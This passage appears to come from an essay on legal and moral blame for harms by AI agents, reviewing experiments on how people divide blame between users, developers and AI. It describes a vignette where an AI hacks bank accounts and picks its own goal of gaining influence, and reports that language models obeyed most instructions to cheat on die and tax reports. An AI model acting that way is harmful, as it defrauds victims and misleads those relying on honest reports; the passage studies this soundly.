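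The payment does not measure blame, however the parties divide it. Under strict liability, a firm whose agent evaded a careful check owes as much for the same harm as a firm that switched off its checks after seeing its agent lie.

AB 316 does not address blame either, although its supporters sometimes described it in moral terms. The Children's Advocacy Institute compared operators to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. That owner is to blame for being negligent, and would be even if the dog could pay the damages. But an owner who kept a gentle dog on a lead might have to pay for an unexpected bite without deserving any blame.

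## Experiments on how people assign blame along a chain

California bars lawyers from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but jurors may still believe it did. Psychologists have measured how people divide blame between a person and an AI, and economists have measured what people gain by handing an unpleasant choice to someone else.

### The bank-hacking story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote a story about an AI that hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. The attack is traced to a user called Henry Brown. In the basic version, he asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself that hacking was the best way.

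Participants rated how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen the result. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so a participant could blame both fully, or neither. Carro and Lagnado recruited British and American participants online, 50 for their first study and about 160 for each of the other four. Between versions, they changed who made which choices and who else was involved.

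| What happens in the story | Mean blame for Brown | Mean blame for the AI | Mean blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 87.1 | 57.3 | |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 93.9 | 25.9 | |
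| Brown orders the hacking; the developer had ignored its own test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Brown asks for money and goes shopping; the developer had not tested properly | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Brown orders the hacking; the AI has two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 (language model), 49.7 (tool) | |
| Brown asks for money; the AI has two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (tool) | |

Brown's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means. This drop may not support the decision claim, because Brown also behaved differently in the two stories. In one he ordered a crime, and the text calls him "a malicious user", while in the other he made a request that sounds innocent. A manager who orders false accusations is worse than one who only asks for payment, even if their agents make the same number of choices.

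The version where the AI also chooses the goal is a better test of autonomy. Brown only mentions that he would like to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides to raise money to increase its own influence. The average blame assigned to Brown was 49.4, compared with 49.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, with just over fifty people reading each version, the study could have missed a real difference of about a dozen points.

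Brown's score of 49.4 in that version is surprisingly high, since he gave the AI no task. Participants disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so the average probably mixes people who excused him with people who suspected him of dropping a hint. It doesn't establish that he was half to blame.

Ratings of what Brown could have foreseen followed the same pattern as blame. They were 81 when he ordered the hacking, 42 when the AI chose the means and 41 when it chose everything. This fits the idea that autonomy excuses a user only by making the result harder to predict. But the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and someone who had already decided to blame Brown may then have said he could have foreseen the result.

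### Changing the cast

Swapping the roles shows that people hold a human to a higher standard than an AI. They gave Brown 49.7 and the AI 25.9 for the same vague request for money, and 93.9 and 73.7 respectively for the same decision to hack. Carro and Lagnado did not test a version in which one person makes the vague request to another, so the swap cannot show whether delegating to an AI reduces a person's blame more than delegating to a human would.

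In an earlier experiment on direct orders, *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 British participants about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. Ben's blame averaged 91.0 and Adam's 83.4. Ben received far more blame than the obedient AI did, but Adam's score was close to the 86.7 given to the person who instructed the AI. The crimes differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people don't divide a fixed amount of blame, since having a fully responsible adult carry out the attack did little to reduce Adam's.

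Adding a developer to the story, by contrast, seems to reduce Brown's blame for the vague request, which was 49.7 without the developer and 36.4 with one. Carro and Lagnado attribute the drop to the developer. However, the version with the developer also leaves out Brown's political campaign, as did their 50-person study, where his blame averaged 45. In samples of this size, the gap between 45 and 36.4 could easily be due to chance.

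That version also contains the only unsupervised run in the five studies. Brown makes his request and goes grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to watch the AI continuously, and watching might have caught the hacking in time. Participants do not seem to have held this much against him. Perhaps they thought it normal to go shopping while an assistant worked, or perhaps the developer's failure to test overshadowed it. The story introduces both failures at once, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of either. Brown is also much more sympathetic than the invoice firm, since he only sent one request to an assistant that millions of people use.

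Describing the AI as two parts had a larger effect. Carro and Lagnado told participants that a language model had planned the hacking and a separate "agentic tool" had carried it out. Brown's blame for the vague request fell to 28.2, well below both 49.7 and 45, although he had done nothing different. Any modern agent has these two parts, so participants had only read a more detailed description of the same kind of machine.

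A defence lawyer could use this by showing the jury a diagram of the invoice agent with separate boxes for the planner, the memory, the search tool and the email tool. The diagram might make the firm's role seem smaller to the jury without adding any fact about what the firm did. Beebee's objection to counting events applies here, because the number of boxes depends on who draws the diagram. The effect did not appear when Brown had ordered the hacking, so a diagram would probably not help a firm much if it had told its agent to lie.

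### Longer and weaker chains

The psychologists Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz published "Intervening Causation and the Mitigation of Responsibility for Harm" in 1981. Cheung and colleagues cite it as evidence that people assign less responsibility for outcomes that the actor did not foresee. They also place it among studies in which the second person acts unknowingly, or under pressure that the first person created. Such a person resembles the frightened traders in the squib case more than an AI agent that considers its options and picks one.

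Cheung and colleagues also tested a version in which another event follows the second person's act. Veronica survives with a permanently damaged leg, and later dies when the injury makes her fall down a flight of stairs. The 99 participants rated both men less causally responsible and less deserving of punishment, and thought the death was less foreseeable, but they did not blame the men significantly less. Average responsibility ratings still stayed high, above 75 for both men.

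In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues varied whether each man wanted Veronica to die. Participants judged Adam more leniently when he had not wanted her death, whatever Ben wanted. An operator who never wanted the harm can expect similar leniency, but it depends on the operator's state of mind and would apply equally after one decision or four hundred.

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, by Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann, reports three experiments with 1,302 participants that varied the number of links between an action and its outcome and the strength of each link. Longer chains and weaker links led to milder judgments, but the effects were small once the researchers controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with distance.

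Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, explains why longer chains reduce blame. People tend to see a chain as a weaker connection than a direct cause, so they infer that the person at the start was less able to foresee the outcome and judge that person more gently. According to Carro and Lagnado, the effect of distance tends to disappear when people think the links are strong enough. That should worry an operator whose agent can get around most obstacles, because such an agent makes even a long chain strong.

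Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, tested the related idea that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome if their action would have produced it in many circumstances. Woodward calls this insensitive causation. In one experiment, job candidates prepare for an exam on one of two topics without knowing which will come up. A candidate who spends three days studying both topics has a 50% chance of passing either way. One who spends them on a single topic has a 70% chance if that topic comes up and 30% if it doesn't, which also averages 50% if the topics are equally likely. Among candidates who passed, participants gave those who had studied both topics an average responsibility rating of 69.8, compared with 52.8 for those who had studied only the topic that came up.

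When Grinfeld and colleagues asked about candidates who failed, those who had gambled on the wrong topic scored 67.2 for responsibility, and those who had studied both topics scored 46.9. This reversed the result for candidates who succeeded. By analogy, the result for success suggests that an operator should be less responsible for a harm that needed an unlikely set of circumstances, but operators seldom want the harm, so failure is the closer comparison. An operator who leaves an agent unreviewed and hopes for the best has more in common with the candidate who gambled.

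### The missing test of elapsed time

None of these studies varied elapsed time separately from the number of steps. In the bank-hacking stories, the longest gap mentioned is a trip to buy groceries. Veronica's later death involves both a delay and a fall, much as Walter Barclay's death in the Philadelphia shooting case involved both a delay and accidents. The three or five days that the candidates study are a measure of their effort rather than of a wait.

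These experiments therefore do not directly support the time claim, but they do not refute it either. Nagel and Waldmann studied a related question about physical distance in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*. People often seem to feel less obliged to help strangers who are far away, but distance usually brings other differences, such as less direct information about the victim and less power to help. Across five experiments that separated these factors, distance by itself did not affect how obliged people felt. Elapsed time may likewise have no effect by itself.

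A proper test could use four versions of the invoice story, in which the agent makes either one decision or four hundred and sends the false accusation either in the tenth minute or on the thirtieth day. In every version, the experimenters would have to tell participants whether the manager could have read the log in the meantime. Otherwise some participants would excuse the manager because thirty days had passed, others would blame the manager for not checking the log during that time, and the two reactions might cancel out in the average.

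### Paying someone else to look bad

Delegating a decision can protect a person from blame even when nothing is hidden. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, which they later exchanged for money. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave 9 each to players A and B and 1 each to the other two. Player A could choose a division or let B choose, and B gained as much as A from the unfair one. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

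When A chose the unfair division, the losing players took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Everyone knew the rules and could see that A had passed up the chance to guarantee a fair result.

The threat of punishment also raised the share of A players who delegated from 17% to 56%. Delegating earned A an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When other groups played ten rounds, the losing players did not become harsher towards delegators, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

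Delegating to a machine protected A less than delegating to B did. In another version of the experiment, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a known 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. When it did, the losing players took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as much as when B chose that division, but less than the 4.64 they took when A chose it directly. Bartling and Fischbacher did not test an AI agent, which is somewhere between B and the die because it weighs options as B does but gains nothing from the result.

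They also proposed a formula for responsibility. Each player's share is the amount by which that player's move raised the probability of the unfair outcome, divided by the total increase. In the main experiment, about 39% of groups ended with the unfair division, and B chose it in 40% of the cases where A delegated. If the losing players expected these frequencies, delegating raised the probability from about 39% to 40%, and B's choice raised it from 40% to 100%:

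- A's share: (0.40 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 2%
- B's share: (1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 98%

The 2% is low because the formula compares A with the average A player, who was not very fair either. If A is instead compared with a player who guaranteed a fair outcome by choosing it, delegating raised the probability of an unfair outcome from zero to 40%, and A's share becomes 40%. The losing players took about a quarter of their combined deduction from A, which falls between the two figures. The invoice firm would prefer to be compared with the average firm, since many others may also leave their agents unreviewed. The debtor would compare it with a firm that approves messages to employers before they are sent. Her comparison is better for judging carelessness, because carelessness depends on what the firm should have done.

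People sometimes punish a delegator less without good reason. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports a variation in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Delegating therefore guaranteed an unfair outcome and should have made the delegator look no better than someone who chose unfairly in person. Delegators still received less punishment and earned more, while the intermediary received more punishment than when the delegator chose directly. The intermediary did not receive this extra punishment in cases where they could only start a random draw.

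### Instructions that leave the cheating unsaid

Delegation can change what people ask for as well as what others think of them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die that they saw on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so lying paid. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a simple program, which took its instructions in one of three ways:

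| How the participant gave instructions | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| No program: the participant reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| A choice of example data to train the program on | About 50% |
| A dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

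Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can get the program to lie without spelling out the lie. They found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their feelings, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Only the dial setting at one extreme counted as honest, and the other six counted as some degree of cheating, which made honesty unusually hard to achieve. Even so, the pattern of cheating held when the researchers measured how much people cheated and not just whether they did.

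Operators of current agents usually write their instructions in ordinary language, and experiments with such instructions found milder results. When 390 people wrote instructions for a language model or for another person, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, as the writers themselves described them. That was roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not clearly ask for more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a tax version of the task, where the money went to the Red Cross, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

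Language models obeyed instructions to cheat fully much more often than people did. The models obeyed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task, while human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40%, although they earned more by obeying. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But the comparison shows what a firm can lose when it replaces a clerk with an agent, since the clerk might have refused to write to the debtor's employer. The most effective remedy Köbis and colleagues tried was to explicitly forbid misreporting at the end of the user's own instruction, which an operator could do by adding one sentence.

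In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people dealing with a language model behaved about as generously when another player had chosen to use it as when it had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour). Unlike some experiments, this one does not suggest that delegating to AI makes people behave worse.

The die experiments show that some people prefer vague instructions because they offer deniability, which is a reason to examine such instructions closely. An operator who writes "get the money however you can", hoping that the agent will lie, is more to blame than one who never considered the possibility. But either operator could have written those words, and an average across hundreds of strangers cannot show which one did.

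### From what people judge to what is deserved

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still blamed humans, above all the developer, when the AI had chosen the crime. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody could *fairly* be blamed for some acts of a machine, and evidence that people blame someone anyway does not refute that. Such blame might even be an example of the scapegoating that Danaher feared.

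There are good reasons to give such surveys some weight in law. Carro and Lagnado point out that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, and Hart and Honoré built their account of free and deliberate acts on it. In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro reject the "legal realist" view that judges use the language of proximate cause only to disguise a moral verdict they have already reached. If proximate cause is a real legal principle that draws on ordinary causal judgment, careful measurements of that judgment help to show what the principle is. Fairness is another reason, since people can more easily obey a law that matches what they expect.

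The argument is strongest where a rule leaves the decision to ordinary judgment, as when a jury decides what a reasonable person would have anticipated, and much weaker where the law has already settled the point. For example, a survey showing that Californians excuse the users of autonomous systems would not restore the defence that their legislature abolished. Online ratings also do not show how a jury would decide, because jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another.

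Moral philosophers cannot simply dismiss popular judgments either, because they rely on similar reactions themselves. Moore's story about the streetcar and Vargas's story about Jeff, the callous manager, are meant to persuade through readers' reactions to them. It is reasonable to trust a reaction more if it persists when irrelevant details change. The tendency to blame people less for what they could not foresee is fairly trustworthy, since it recurs across different stories and matches a principle most people accept on reflection. The leniency shown to Brown when the AI acquired a second part deserves little trust, as does the leniency towards Oexl's delegators, who had made a fair outcome impossible.

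Public leniency toward operators also gives courts a practical reason to be stricter. If juries excuse operators as readily as the Zurich players excused delegators, a firm that wants harsh debt collection without blame has a reason to give its agent a vague goal and stop reading the agent's log.
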